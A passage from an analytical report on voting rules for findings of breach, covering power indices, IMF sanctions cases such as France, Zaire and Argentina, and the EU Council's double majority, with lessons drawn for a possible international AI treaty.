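Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, attacked the use of these indices for the EU. In their example, seven members have one vote each, and five votes pass a proposal. The members are lined up from 1, who wants the least European integration, to 7, who wants the most. Five members can be chosen in 21 ways, and the index gives everyone an equal share. But they argue that 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 could never form a coalition without 5, because any change that both 4 and 6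 prefer to the status quo would also suit 5, who stands between them. Only three five-member coalitions have no such gaps (12345, 23456 and 34567). Members 3, 4 and 5 belong to all three, while 1 and 7 belong to one each, so on this count a member in the middle has three times as much power as a member at either end.

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, replied that Garrett and Tsebelis applied their condition only to the yes side. If members vote for whichever option is closer to their own position, the no side cannot have gaps either. This correction is fair, and it rules out the coalition 23456, because 1 and 7 would have to vote no together from opposite ends of the line. But it does not restore equal power, because the middle three members still belong to both remaining coalitions.

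Their stronger reply is that states' alliances change with the subject. Britain and Spain might be far apart on fishing and close on something else, so a constitution should not depend on who agrees with whom this year. Some evidence for this comes from the EU's Council. Pajala and Widgrén (2004) compared the standard Banzhaf index with three versions that took account of actual politics, and the averages of the three moved towards the standard figures. They concluded that no single ordering of the member states dominated.

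In bodies that make findings, states probably divide along the same lines more often. Russia and China, for instance, opposed both the finding on Iran and the later referral. An AI treaty body would also deal with a narrow range of subjects and the same few suspects, so its disagreements would be less likely to average out than those of a council that votes on subjects as varied as fishing and car emissions.

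Max Albert criticized the theory on more philosophical grounds in *The Voting Power Approach* (2003). He called it a branch of probability that "can safely be ignored by political scientists", because it neither predicts nor explains anything. He also questioned why ignorance about the voters should mean that every division of them into yes and no is equally likely. One could just as well assume that every *number* of yes votes is equally likely.

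In *The voting power approach*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) consider a body of 20 voters. All 20 can vote yes in only one way, but they can split ten against ten in 184,756 ways. Felsenthal and Machover think it would be irrational to treat a unanimous yes and an even split as equally likely when nothing is known about the voters. That is reasonable if the voters are independent. It is less reasonable if they all respond to the same evidence, as governments reading one inspectors' report would, because unanimity is then much more likely than if each vote were a coin toss.

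The choice affects the results. Under Albert's alternative, the chances of being critical in the example of 50, 49 and 1 votes are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, exactly the Shapley-Shubik shares. Garrett and Tsebelis had argued more generally in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999) that conclusions drawn from such indices depend heavily on how one divides up the possible states of the world.

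The theory has made at least one prediction that could be checked, so Albert's other charge, that it predicts nothing, is too strong. Felsenthal and Machover had calculated that the voting rule in the EU's Treaty of Nice would sharply reduce the Council's power to act once it had 27 members, and predicted that the Council would get bogged down unless the threshold was lowered. But the power to act doesn't forecast how many proposals will pass, because sponsors usually count their support before calling a vote.

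Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss assumption against results from American and European elections and rejected it because it exaggerates how often elections in large jurisdictions are close. They studied electorates rather than small councils of governments, so the size of the error may be different for councils. Predictions of real votes should still start from data on how the members behave.

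Leech answers that prediction is a separate task. He quotes Banzhaf, Coleman, and Shapley and Shubik to show that they all distinguished the power a rule confers from the power a member has in practice. He also argues that the coin tosses are unnecessary, because each member's right to vote either way is reason enough to count every combination of votes the rule allows. Some results, such as Luxembourg's lack of power, follow from arithmetic and hold however the members behave.

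This argument is a persuasive defence of using the measures to design a treaty. The drafters cannot know which governments will be allies in 20 years, and it would be strange to give France fewer votes because it often agrees with Germany. But if the argument is right, a power index cannot be used to forecast whether a particular finding will pass.

A power index also leaves out who decides what comes to a vote. *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (Garrett and Tsebelis, 1999) stresses the power to set the agenda and argues that no index can capture it. Felsenthal and Machover reply that analysts can combine the rules of several bodies into one larger rule and measure that. This would work for a treaty under which a technical committee must approve a complaint before the members vote on it, but it would not help much with a chair who delays an awkward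 report until after a summit.

### When the accused state votes no

Findings of breach differ from most votes because the state accused of breaking the treaty, if allowed to vote, will almost certainly vote no. Analysts can build this into the measure without guessing at anyone's politics, because it holds for nearly any government and any member could be the accused state.

Shielding is the effect of a voting rule that makes findings against some states harder to pass than findings against others. One can measure it by treating the accused state's vote as a no and counting how many of the possible combinations of the other members' votes pass a finding. In the example, if A is accused, no finding can pass, because B and C have only 50 votes between them. If B is accused, a finding passes in one of the four combinations, when A and C both vote yes. The figure for C is also one in four.

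Coleman's measures lead to the same figures by a short formula. Since an extra yes can never hurt a proposal, the winning coalitions that include a state outnumber those without it by exactly S. That leaves (W − S) ÷ 2 winning coalitions without the accused state, out of 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions of the other members. The share of divisions in which a finding passes against a state that votes no is therefore:

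power of the body to act × (1 − the accused state's power to prevent)

For A this is 3/8 × 0, or zero. For B and C it is 3/8 × 2/3, or 1/4. Under the two-thirds threshold, B would be as safe as A, and C would be the only member the body could ever find in breach.

Allies need separate treatment, because their votes depend on politics. If an ally is sure to side with the accused state, its vote becomes a fixed no as well. Should B be accused while C is its ally, A would be left with 50 votes and the finding would fail, so C's single vote would protect B completely. The accuser's vote can be fixed as a yes in the same way. Garrett and Tsebelis's council of seven equal members, where five votes pass a proposal, shows how quickly a few certain votes add up:

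| Votes fixed in advance | Divisions in which a finding passes |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 128 (23%) |
| Accused state votes no | 7 of 64 (11%) |
| Accused state votes no, accuser votes yes | 6 of 32 (19%) |
| Accused state and one ally vote no | 1 of 32 (3%) |
| Accused state and two allies vote no | None |

When all seven council members have one vote each, each gets the same protection from its own no vote. Any difference in protection comes from allies on the council, so a state with two dependable allies is immune and a state with none is exposed. The percentages are best used to compare rules or accused states, because strong evidence of a breach could make a real finding far more likely than 11%.

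Some allies vote together without always voting no. Felsenthal and Machover treat such allies as one voter that casts all their votes. If B and C agreed always to vote together, the body would consist of two voters with 50 votes each, and every finding would need both. The pair would then have half the power on the Banzhaf index and could block any finding. Adding up the figures for B and C as separate voters would understate their power, at 40%.

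A treaty could also take away the accused state's vote. This makes no difference if a finding still takes 51 votes, because a missing vote then has the same effect as a no. If a finding instead takes a majority of the remaining votes, A loses its immunity, but B alone could make a finding against A, with 49 of the 50 votes left. A alone could make a finding against either B or C.

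## How do IMF-style weighted votes treat a member in breach?

The IMF, which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, has weighted its members' votes since the 1940s and has a written procedure for members that break their obligations. A finding of breach needs only a majority of the votes cast. The United States has about a sixth of the total votes, so it cannot veto such a finding, as it can some other Fund decisions.

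### Quotas, basic votes and constituencies

Each of the Fund's 191 members pays in a quota, a sum that depends mainly on the size of its economy. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains that the quota also determines a member's votes and how much it can borrow. Under the IMF's Articles of Agreement, a member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of its quota. The SDR is the Fund's unit of account and is worth somewhat more than a dollar. Every member also gets an equal number of basic votes, which together make up 5.502% of all votes.

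By Petróczy's totals, that comes to about 1,450 basic votes per member. Tuvalu has 1,477 votes, nearly all of them basic, while the United States has 831,394. The founders added basic votes as a concession to the legal equality of states, but for decades each member had a fixed 250 while quotas grew. According to Leech, basic votes fell from over 14% of the total in 1956 to 2.1% in 1999. They are now set as a percentage of all votes, which has stopped the decline.

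On the Board of Governors, where finance ministers and central bank heads usually sit, each member casts its own votes. The governors leave most business to an Executive Board of 25 directors. Some directors represent one country, and others represent a group, known as a constituency, whose votes the director must cast as a unit. In 1999 Italy had 3.3% of the votes, but its director cast 4.27% because the total included the votes of other countries in its constituency.

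An accused state that supplies its group's director can therefore use its neighbours' votes in its own defence. If the accused state is a junior member, the director may instead cast that state's votes against it. The state can send a representative to the meeting, but only the director votes. *Voting power in the Bretton Woods institutions* (Leech and Leech, 2003) found that the constituencies give disproportionate power to small European countries, particularly Belgium and the Netherlands, so those two would be safer from a finding of breach than their quotas suggest.

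### The three steps of Article XXVI

If a member fails to meet its obligations, Article XXVI lets the Fund take three measures in order:

| Measure | Who decides | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligibility to borrow from the Fund's general resources | Executive Board | More than half of the votes cast |
| Suspension of voting rights | Executive Board | 70% of total voting power |
| Compulsory withdrawal | Board of Governors | More than half of the governors, with 85% of total voting power |

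Article XXVI doesn't specify a majority for the first step, ineligibility, so the Fund's general rule of a majority of the votes cast applies. The IMF's (2016) list of special majorities is consistent with this, since it includes the 70% and 85% majorities but has no entry for ineligibility. The Fund can also find a member in breach without taking any of the three measures, and the same rule applies.

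The Fund must allow a "reasonable period" between steps, and it can take the next step only if the member remains in breach. The member has a right to hear the complaint and answer it orally and in writing. Under the *By-Laws of the International Monetary Fund*, the Executive Board hears an expulsion case first and makes a recommendation. The member can then argue its case again before the governors.

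An abstention is left out of the count on a finding but works as a no on a suspension or an expulsion, because those thresholds are shares of the total voting power. The Executive Board can meet when the directors present hold only half of that total, so directors with just over a quarter of it could in principle pass a finding.

One clause even reduces the accused member's share of the vote, though only if that member is in debt to the Fund. When the Fund votes on whether a member is misusing its loans, it gives creditors extra votes and takes votes from borrowers. A member that has borrowed the equivalent of its whole quota loses a quarter of its quota-based votes.

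### What the United States can and cannot block

The United States still had the largest vote in the Fund in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The next table uses Petróczy's weights and assumes that every member votes and the accused state votes no. It gives the share of the *other* members' votes that the accusers would need.

| Accused state | Its share of the votes | Needed for a finding or ineligibility | Needed for suspension |
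|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 59.9% | 83.8% |
| China | 6.08% | 53.2% | 74.5% |
| Argentina | 0.66% | 50.3% | 70.5% |
| Tuvalu | 0.03% | 50.0% | 70.0% |

The rule shields the United States, but only moderately at the first step. Even with the rest of the G7 (Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada), it would have 41% of the votes and would need several more allies to defeat a finding. It could stop a suspension much more easily, since the support of Japan, Germany and France would give its side 32% of the votes, which is enough.

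The United States alone can block any decision that needs 85% of the votes, because all the other members together have only 83.51%. It can therefore veto another member's expulsion, but not its own. A member must lose its voting rights before the Fund can expel it, and under rules reproduced in the IMF's *The Third Amendment*, a suspended member's votes no longer count towards the total. The remaining 83.51 points would become the new total, so expelling the United States would take 85% of that, or about 71 of the original points. The vote on suspension would therefore matter most to an accused United States, which would depend on its allies to block it.

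Small states have some protection at the last step too, since more than half of the governors must agree to an expulsion. The 95 smallest members have only about 5% of the votes, but they could block an expulsion if they all refused. Some scholars have proposed adding a similar count of states to the Fund's other decisions.

### Keynes's warning about high thresholds

During the planning of the Fund in 1943, the American side wanted a four-fifths majority for major decisions. The United States was expected to have 33% of the votes, enough to block any such decision. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, preferred simple majorities. As Leech recounts, he told the House of Lords that gold-producing countries might use the four-fifths rule to stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar. In a letter, he added that the rule would "limit the power of the US with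 respect to changes it may desire".

The Americans prevailed, and in 1969 the members raised the threshold from 80% to 85% so that the United States could contribute less and still keep its veto. But Keynes's point still holds, because China, India, Russia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia together have 15.5% of the votes and could block an expulsion that every other member wanted.

Leech measured the effect with Coleman's indices, using the weights of 1999, when the United States had 17.55% of the votes:

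| Majority required | Power of the body to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 76% |
| 60% | 22% | 98% | 28% |
| 70% | 3.2% | almost 100% | 3.3% |
| 85% | 0.0012% | 100% | 0.0012% |

At an 85% threshold, a proposal passes in about one of every 80,000 possible divisions of the members. Raising the threshold from 50% to 85% makes the already strong American power to prevent action certain and eliminates the American power to initiate it. Other states also gain blocking power, with Japan's power to prevent action rising from 17% to 99.8%.

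Leech concludes that the United States should support simple majorities for everything. That is good advice for a state that wants the Fund to act, but not for one that expects to be accused. If we apply the previous section's shielding formula to his figures, a finding under a simple majority passes against the United States in 12% of the ways the other members can split, against Japan in 42%, and against a tiny state in almost 50%. With a 70% threshold, the share falls to 0.7% for Japan and to less than one in 200,000 for the United States. A capable state negotiating an AI treaty could accept a modest weight in exchange for a high threshold.

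Petróczy's more recent weights give similar results. The American share of the Banzhaf power falls from 23.26% at a 50% threshold to 2.91% at 85%, where it equals the shares of Japan, China and Germany. Petróczy then looked for the threshold at which members' power best matches their votes. Two measures of total distance are lowest at about 58%, where the United States has 16.94% of the power. A third measure, the largest mismatch for any single member, is lowest at 60%. The body's power to act is 26% at the 58% threshold and 20% at the 60% threshold. A close match between power and votes makes sense as a reward for financial contributions but is a less obvious goal for findings of breach.

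The tiny figures for the power to act are calculated as if members voted at random. When nearly 200 members vote that way, the yes votes are almost always close to half of the total. Real governments agree much more often, so the figures should not be read as forecasts of deadlock. In 1993, for example, the Executive Board agreed without dissent to pledge some of the Fund's gold as security for loans, a decision that needed 85% of the votes.

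### France and Czechoslovakia

The Fund's first serious case involved one of its largest members. In January 1948 France wanted to devalue the franc and have more than one exchange rate. The Fund agreed that a devaluation was desirable but objected to the multiple rates because it thought they would give French exporters an unfair advantage, according to the Office of the Historian's *Current Economic Developments, Lot 70D467*, a US State Department record. France rejected the Fund's compromise proposals. On 25 January the Fund announced it could not permit the change, and France went ahead the next day, as the journal *International Organization* reported in *International Monetary Fund* (1948).

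France lost access to the Fund's money and remained ineligible until 1954, although it had the fourth-largest quota among the states that had joined, on the original figures in the IMF's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*. The original Articles made this easier because a member that changed its exchange rate over the Fund's objection became ineligible unless the Fund decided otherwise. France would therefore have needed a majority to escape the penalty. The present Articles keep a similar default for members that fail to provide currency in exchange for SDRs as required. Drafters of an AI treaty could likewise make a sanction follow from a finding of breach unless members vote to lift it.

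However, the penalty had little effect on France at first. France had already drawn $125 million of its $525 million quota, nearly as much as the rules allowed in twelve months, and had told the Fund it did not intend to draw more, according to Papers Past's *International Fund Refuses Approval*, a newspaper report from the time. It remained a member and kept its new exchange rates.

Other breaches led to no penalty. American Foreign Relations' *International Monetary Fund and World Bank* describes how the Truman and Eisenhower administrations accepted European trade discrimination and currency controls against the dollar, which clearly violated the Fund's rules, because they wanted Europe to recover. The voting rule played no visible part, since the United States had the most votes and the strongest grounds for complaint but chose not to object.

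Czechoslovakia is the only member the Fund has expelled. According to the IMF's *Becoming a Universal Institution*, a chapter of its official history, Czechoslovakia changed its exchange rate without consulting the Fund and then refused to supply the data needed to assess the new rate. Its membership ended on 31 December 1954. Its original quota was $125 million, compared with $2,750 million for the United States, so its own votes could not have protected it.

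Comparing France with Czechoslovakia cannot show how much the votes mattered, because size, conduct and Cold War politics could each explain why Czechoslovakia was treated more harshly. France, the larger state, lost its borrowing rights, and Czechoslovakia lost its membership for what looks like much the same offence. France had consulted the Fund and kept talking to it, while Czechoslovakia had stopped cooperating. *The Membership of Czechoslovakia in the International Monetary Fund* also recounts that the communists took power in Prague in 1948 and turned the country's foreign policy toward the East.

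### Zaire and the power to suspend

Until 1989 the Fund had no formal step between ineligibility and expulsion. The IMF's *Carrots and Sticks*, another chapter of the official history, explains that this was awkward because most members in breach had stopped repaying their loans, and expelling them would have made the money nearly impossible to recover.

In 1986 the Saudi director suggested letting the Fund suspend a member's votes. Directors from developing countries objected, and in 1989 the Executive Board settled for a milder step, a public declaration that a member was not cooperating. No one expected this to recover much money, and in 1990 the United States revived the idea of suspension. An amendment to the Articles needs the approval of three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, so on Leech's measure the United States had practically no power to initiate one. But the Fund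 was short of money, and nearly every member wanted an increase in quotas, which also needed American votes. The United States refused to let the increase take effect until the members had ratified the amendment. Few directors liked tying the two together, but the amendment came into force in November 1992.

Keynes was only partly right. High thresholds do let others block the United States, but its own veto gave it something to trade, and a power index that treats each decision separately does not measure this. An accused state could bargain the same way. For example, if an AI treaty set a similar threshold for the budget, the state could withhold its votes on the budget until the other members dropped the case against it.

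Zaire was one of the first countries the Fund used the new power against. The Managing Director issued a complaint about its unpaid debts in January 1991, the Fund declared it ineligible that September, and the Executive Board later suspended its votes. The country, by then the Democratic Republic of the Congo, cleared its arrears in 2002. The Fund went further with Sudan, which owed more than six times its quota by the end of 1999, and opened expulsion proceedings, but Sudan is still a member.

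The Fund follows an eleven-step timetable for unpaid debts. The staff send a reminder as soon as a payment is late, the Managing Director issues a complaint after two months, and the Executive Board declares the member ineligible within a year. No government has to accuse another to start the process, which is an advantage when the state in breach is powerful. The timetable works because a missed payment is easy to establish. An AI treaty could use a similar one for overdue declarations of chips, but hardly for a secret training run.

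*Carrots and Sticks* lists eleven countries that had long-standing arrears in the 1990s and that the Fund had declared ineligible, including Peru, Zambia, Vietnam and Somalia. Together, the eleven have 1.6% of the votes on present weights. Losing its votes did Zaire very little harm, since they could almost never have changed a result. The same penalty would be much heavier for the United States or China, but the members have never tried to impose it on a state of that size.

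### Argentina

Argentina's case is closer to what an AI treaty would face, because it was about false information. In July 2011 the Fund found Argentina in breach of its duty to provide accurate figures for inflation and economic output (IMF, *Press Release No. 16/497*, 2016). Critics had long suspected that the official figures understated inflation. The Executive Board issued a statement of concern in September 2012. It then decided that Argentina had made too little progress and issued a declaration of censure on 1 February 2013.

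The Board set a deadline of September 2013. If Argentina missed it, the Fund could declare the country ineligible and suspend its voting rights, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Fund censures Argentina over inflation figures* (2013). That December the Board noted that Argentina had not adopted the measures it had called for, but it never declared Argentina ineligible. In 2015 it recognised "material progress", found that Argentina was still not fully compliant, and extended the process by a year. It lifted the censure in November 2016, more than five years after the original finding.

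Argentina has less than 1% of the votes, so its own voting weight cannot have caused the slow pace. Its allies may have helped delay the process, or the directors may have preferred to give it time to fix its statistics. A five-year delay was bearable in a dispute over inflation figures, but under an AI treaty, a state that had misreported its chips could use that time to train several generations of models.

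### Limits of the comparison with an AI treaty

France is the strongest evidence that weighted votes need not protect a large member from penalties. But it had far fewer votes than the United States, which has never faced any of the measures in Article XXVI. The closest test came in August 1971, when the United States stopped converting foreign governments' dollars into gold, which was how it had chosen to meet its exchange-rate obligations. The Fund did not declare the United States ineligible, but West Germany and Canada had already let their currencies float, so the Fund would have had trouble singling out the United States even under equal votes.

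These cases do not show how the members would have voted. Leech notes that the Fund very rarely holds a formal vote and that directors usually talk until they reach a consensus, though probably in what Payton called "the shadow of the vote". If the staff or directors drop a case because the accused state has too many friends, no defeat is recorded. The absence of failed votes to find large members in breach is therefore poor evidence that the rule treats them fairly.

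The effect of the Fund's main sanction, ineligibility to borrow from it, also depends on how much a member needs money. Ineligibility hurts a country that has run out of foreign currency and has no other lender, but it would have little effect on a state that does not expect to borrow. The members with the most votes are generally the ones that lend, so the unequal record may be due more to differences in borrowing than to differences in voting power.

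A body that only inspected data centres would have no such hold over the United States or China. It might get one if members shared access to something valuable, such as advanced chips or jointly built models, and a state in breach could lose that access. The strongest states would still be the hardest to deprive, because they would supply most of what the others shared. Expulsion would work even less well than it does for debtors, since it would free the accused state from inspections.

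## How does the EU's double majority work, and what has it decided?

Several proposals for reforming the IMF would keep its weighted votes but add a second count in which every member has one vote. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations*, call this rule "count and account". Each member votes once, and the organisation counts the yes votes and adds up the weights of the members who cast them. The weights may depend on money, population or use of the organisation's resources. A proposal passes only if it has a majority of both members and weights. The Council of the EU uses the same idea with higher thresholds, and its members have voted on several cases against fellow members.

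### Count and account

The rule comes from a dispute in Moravia. After Rabbi Menahem Mendel Krochmal moved to Kremsier in 1635, his new congregation asked him to settle an election for synagogue attendant. Forty of the 45 members had voted for one candidate. The other five were a rich man, his two sons and his two sons-in-law, who together paid 60% of the tithes. By custom, a candidate needed a majority of both the members and the tithes they paid, so the family could block the other 40.

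Krochmal upheld the custom, partly because those who would pay more for the attendant deserved more say. But he noticed that some of the salary would come from a fund to which members contributed per person. He recalculated the contributions and concluded that the candidate's supporters would pay most of the money after all.

The family could never have lost a vote while it held 60% of the weight, however many people opposed it. A state with more than half of the world's computing power would be in the same position under an AI treaty that weighted votes by computing power. The case also shows how much can depend on the choice of measure, since Krochmal changed the result without changing the rule.

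O'Neill and Peleg first argue that states could easily agree on count and account, because half is such an obvious threshold that a critic would struggle to justify another number. However, they concede that none of the similar rules they found sets both thresholds at half. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, requires 60% of its member countries and 60% of the contributions. OPEC's development fund requires two-thirds of its members and 70% of the contributions.

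The closest precedent for an AI treaty is the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Changing some of its original targets required the support of two-thirds of the voting parties, which together had to account for two-thirds of total consumption of the chemicals. The states that used the most therefore had the most weight, as the states with the most computing power would if votes were allocated by computing power. But the rule did not apply to findings of breach.

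Their next argument is that other ways of helping small states can backfire. The IMF's basic votes, the equal allotment that every member gets, are supposed to help them. O'Neill and Peleg imagine five members whose sizes are in the proportions 3, 4, 4, 4 and 10, with 51 of 100 votes needed to pass a proposal:

| Division of the 100 votes | Smallest member | Each middle member | Largest member |
|---|---|---|---|
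| All by size | 12 | 16 | 40 |
| 25 shared equally, 75 by size | 14 | 17 | 35 |

In the first row, the smallest member can give the largest a majority (52 votes). In the second, those two have only 49 votes and the three middle members have 51, so the smallest member has no power even though it has gained two votes. Such cases are unlikely in a large organisation, but they cannot happen under count and account. Peleg proved that this rule always distributes power at least as equally as a vote by weight alone.

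O'Neill and Peleg also argue that the rule has the right symbolism, because it treats states as equals in one count and as unequal contributors in the other. This argument applies well to findings of breach, because an accused government would find it harder to blame a few rich states, or many small ones, for a finding that had passed both counts.

Although the double majority distributes power more equally, it does not make findings easier to pass, because any proposal that passes both counts would also have passed by weight alone at the same threshold. The second count can only defeat findings. The double majority therefore protects every accused state at least as well as a weighted vote does, and it protects a state with many small states on its side much better. O'Neill and Peleg's study of UN votes suggests that the double 50% rule blocks only slightly more proposals than a simple majority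 of states does, but this might not hold for a close vote on whether a powerful state had broken a treaty.

### Proposals for the IMF

In *Reforming the IMF's Weighted Voting System* (about 2005), Rapkin and Strand recommended count and account for the Fund. They would drop basic votes, since the count of members already treats states as equals, and base the weights on the size of each economy. The Fund already counts both members and weighted votes when it amends its Articles or expels a member. But adopting the rule would require an amendment, which the United States can block.

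Strand and Rapkin simulated the rule on the Fund's Executive Board in a companion study, *Voting Power Implications of a Double Majority Voting Procedure* (2005). They found, as they had expected, that developing countries gained voting power.

Chowla, Oatham and Wren (2007), in *Bridging the democratic deficit*, counted the states a developing country would need on its side to block a decision. They compared members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with the Fund's other 154 members at the time. To block a decision that needed 70% of the votes, the non-OECD members needed at least their 48 largest economies, including both China and Saudi Arabia. If either defected, all the rest together could not block it. If the decision also needed 70% of the member states, any 60 or so countries could have blocked it.

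On ordinary decisions, the directors of the G7 countries needed only the Belgian director's votes to reach a majority. Together, those eight directors represented 35 countries. Under the double majority, the eight developing-country directors who led constituencies could have blocked them.

These gains depend on what the second count measures. Dominique Strauss-Kahn raised the idea of a double majority shortly before he became head of the Fund in 2007. A month before he took office, the Bretton Woods Project's *Double majority decision making at the IMF* warned that counting directors instead of states would change little:

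| Group | By quota | By director | By member state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 66% | 50% | 42% |
| Developing countries in Africa | 4% | 8.3% | 25% |

The Democratic Republic of the Congo would even have done worse in the count of directors than in the count by quota, because it shared one director with 23 other states.

Supporters disagree about what kind of power the rule would give developing countries. Chowla and colleagues emphasise blocking. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, argued that creditors would keep their negative (blocking) power while developing countries gained some positive power, because creditors would have to bargain for their support. Both are right on Coleman's measures, because a small state whose vote almost never matters by weight can still complete a majority of states. Its power to initiate action therefore rises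 along with its power to prevent it. The rule would also make it harder for the Fund as a whole to act.

Applying the change to findings of breach would help small members most. A bare majority of members, even if all of them are small, can already block an expulsion, and they could then defeat a finding too. The United States, if accused, would gain much less, because it would have only one of the 191 votes in the new count. It would keep its present share of the weighted votes.

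The Atlantic Council later proposed a similar rule for the Fund and the World Bank and suggested population as an alternative second measure. The Fund has not adopted any version of this rule for ordinary decisions.

The Global Environment Facility also has a double majority rule, but its members try to reach consensus first and, as of 2007, had never needed it, according to Chowla and colleagues. The rule may still have affected how members bargained.

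### The EU Council's rule

Ministers from all 27 EU governments sit in the Council, which adopts about 80% of EU legislation by double majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. To pass, a proposal needs votes in favour from at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

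The rule is stricter when the proposal does not come from the European Commission (the EU's executive) or the EU's foreign-policy chief. Article 238 of the treaty then requires 72% of the states, or 20 of 27, again with 65% of the population (European Union, 2016). Eight states are then enough to block a proposal by numbers alone, compared with thirteen for an ordinary proposal. An AI treaty could copy this distinction, so that a finding would be easier to pass if the inspectors proposed it than if a rival government did.

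A further clause protects the rest of the Council from its largest members. States with more than 35% of the population can block a proposal, but only if there are at least four of them. If three or fewer vote against it, the proposal passes whatever their population. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the populations that apply in 2026, and they produce these results:

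| States voting no | Their share of the population | Is the proposal blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and Italy | 46.84% | No |
| Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 46.97% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Luxembourg and Malta | 33.93% | No |
| The 13 smallest states | 9.6% | Yes |

The three largest states therefore need one more member, and Malta, with 0.13% of the population, would do.

*Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues, 2018) treats the four-state clause as negligible. When the EU had 28 members, the clause changed the result for only ten combinations of states. With the 2026 populations, the number is 20, out of about 134 million ways the Council can divide. But Germany belongs to 18 of those 20 combinations, usually with France or Italy. If Germany were accused and its closest partners defended it, the clause could decide the case. A power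 index doesn't reflect this because it counts a likely alliance as just one division among millions.

The population count still protects large states. The next table shows the share of the *other* states' population that the accusers would need if the accused state voted no and the four-state clause did not apply. In every case, they would also need 15 of the other 26 states.

| Accused state | Its share of the population | Share of the others' population needed |
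|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.47% | 79.7% |
| France | 15.18% | 76.6% |
| Hungary | 2.11% | 66.4% |
| Malta | 0.13% | 65.1% |

Excluding the accused state removes this difference. Where one state cannot vote, Article 238 applies the percentages to the remaining states and their population, so every case needs the support of states with 65% of that population. This lowers the share needed against Germany by almost 15 percentage points but barely changes it for Malta. Germany's allies can still vote, however, and France, Italy and any two other states could still block the decision.

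### The square-root rule

People have long disagreed about whether population should count in full. Penrose, who devised the measure of voting power described earlier, argued in 1946 that a state's power in such a council should grow with the square root of its population. He wanted every citizen to have the same influence on the outcome, whichever country they lived in.

*Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) sets out his argument in two steps. Suppose each country decides its position by a majority vote of its citizens, and each citizen is equally likely to vote yes or no. One citizen's vote changes the result only if the others are evenly split. In a country of N voters, the chance of that is about √(2/(πN)). This is roughly 1 in 1,250 for a million voters and 1 in 2,500 for four million, so each citizen of a country with four times as many voters has half the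 chance of deciding its position.

A citizen's influence on the council is that chance multiplied by the country's power there. The larger country has four times the people but needs only twice the power to make up for the halved chance, so power should follow the square root of population.

Giving states *votes* in proportion to the square root does not automatically give them *power* in that proportion. In 2004 two Polish scientists, Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, found a threshold that brings the two close together. Their system became known as the Jagiellonian compromise. The threshold, as a share of all the votes, is:

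½ × (1 + √(total population) ÷ sum of the square roots of each state's population)

For the EU's 2026 populations this comes to about 61.6%. Germany, with 18.5% of the people, would have 10.0% of the votes, and Malta would have 0.8%. If Germany were accused and voted no, the accusers would need 68.4% of the other states' votes. For Hungary the figure would be 63.7%, and for Malta 62.1%. The gap between Germany and Malta would shrink from nearly 15 points under the present population count to about six.

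The Polish government proposed the compromise at an EU summit in 2007 but did not get it (*Invariably Suboptimal*, 2008). Poland had a good deal to lose, because the Treaty of Nice, then in force, gave it 27 votes to Germany's 29, although Germany had about twice as many people. France had the same number of votes as Germany, and according to O'Neill and Peleg it had opposed a population count in 1997 because that would have favoured its larger neighbour.

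Small states also lost weight when the new rule replaced the Nice votes in 2014. The 22 smallest members went from 52% of the weighted votes to 30% of the population count, according to *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster*, an article by the campaign group Transport & Environment. That comparison omits the count of states, in which those members had 22 of the 28 votes. The count of states favours the smallest members, while the population count favours the largest. *Invariably Suboptimal* notes that both the Nice votes and the present rule depart strongly from the square-root distribution, and middle-sized states have the most reason to prefer a square-root system.

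Double majorities can also shift power in ways their designers did not intend. When Britain left the EU, every remaining state's share of both counts grew, but Kirsch and colleagues found that the smallest states lost power on the Banzhaf index. Malta lost more than 4%, while Poland gained more than 28%. This was partly because the number of states needed fell from 16 to 15. Small states get most of their power from the count of states, and the lower number made that count easier to pass. If the number had stayed at 16, small states would have gained power and large ones would have lost it. In a treaty body with this kind of rule, one member leaving could change how well the others were protected from findings.

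Penrose's reasoning only partly helps with findings of breach. It shows how to give citizens equal influence over a collective choice, but a finding is supposed to answer a question of fact and law. The reasoning also assumes that citizens vote independently and that governments follow them. Leech and Leech (2009), in *Reforming IMF and World Bank governance*, raise the practical objection that basing IMF votes on the square root of population would break the link between money and votes, which many members consider essential. In an AI treaty, a state with much computing power and few people would similarly object that its votes did not reflect its computing power.

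### France and Germany in 2003

The Council's most famous case against large members predates the present double majority. Under EU budget rules, governments were not supposed to run deficits above 3% of annual output. If the Council decided that a deficit was excessive, it recommended a correction and set a deadline. If the state then failed to act, the Council could find that it had failed, give it notice (a formal order to cut the deficit), and later fine it.

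The Council's early decisions went against two large states, Germany and France. Voting by qualified majority, it found an excessive deficit in Germany in January 2003 and in France that June, according to Dutzler and Hable's *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (2005). Only the Netherlands and Denmark voted against the recommendation to France, and they were not defending it, according to Agence Europe's *France to improve budgetary situation as of 2003* (2003). The Dutch finance minister, Gerrit Zalm, complained that France was getting "more lenient treatment", according to a news report on vLex. He said that Portugal had reduced its structural deficit by 1.5% in one year and that Germany was reducing its own by 1%.

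In October, the Commission asked the Council to find that France had failed to take effective action and to give it notice. In November, it asked the Council to do the same for Germany. The Council's votes on both cases used negotiated weights, which ranged from 2 for Luxembourg to 10 for each of the four largest states. The treaty excluded the accused state's votes and required two-thirds of the rest, but it let France and Germany vote on each other's cases.

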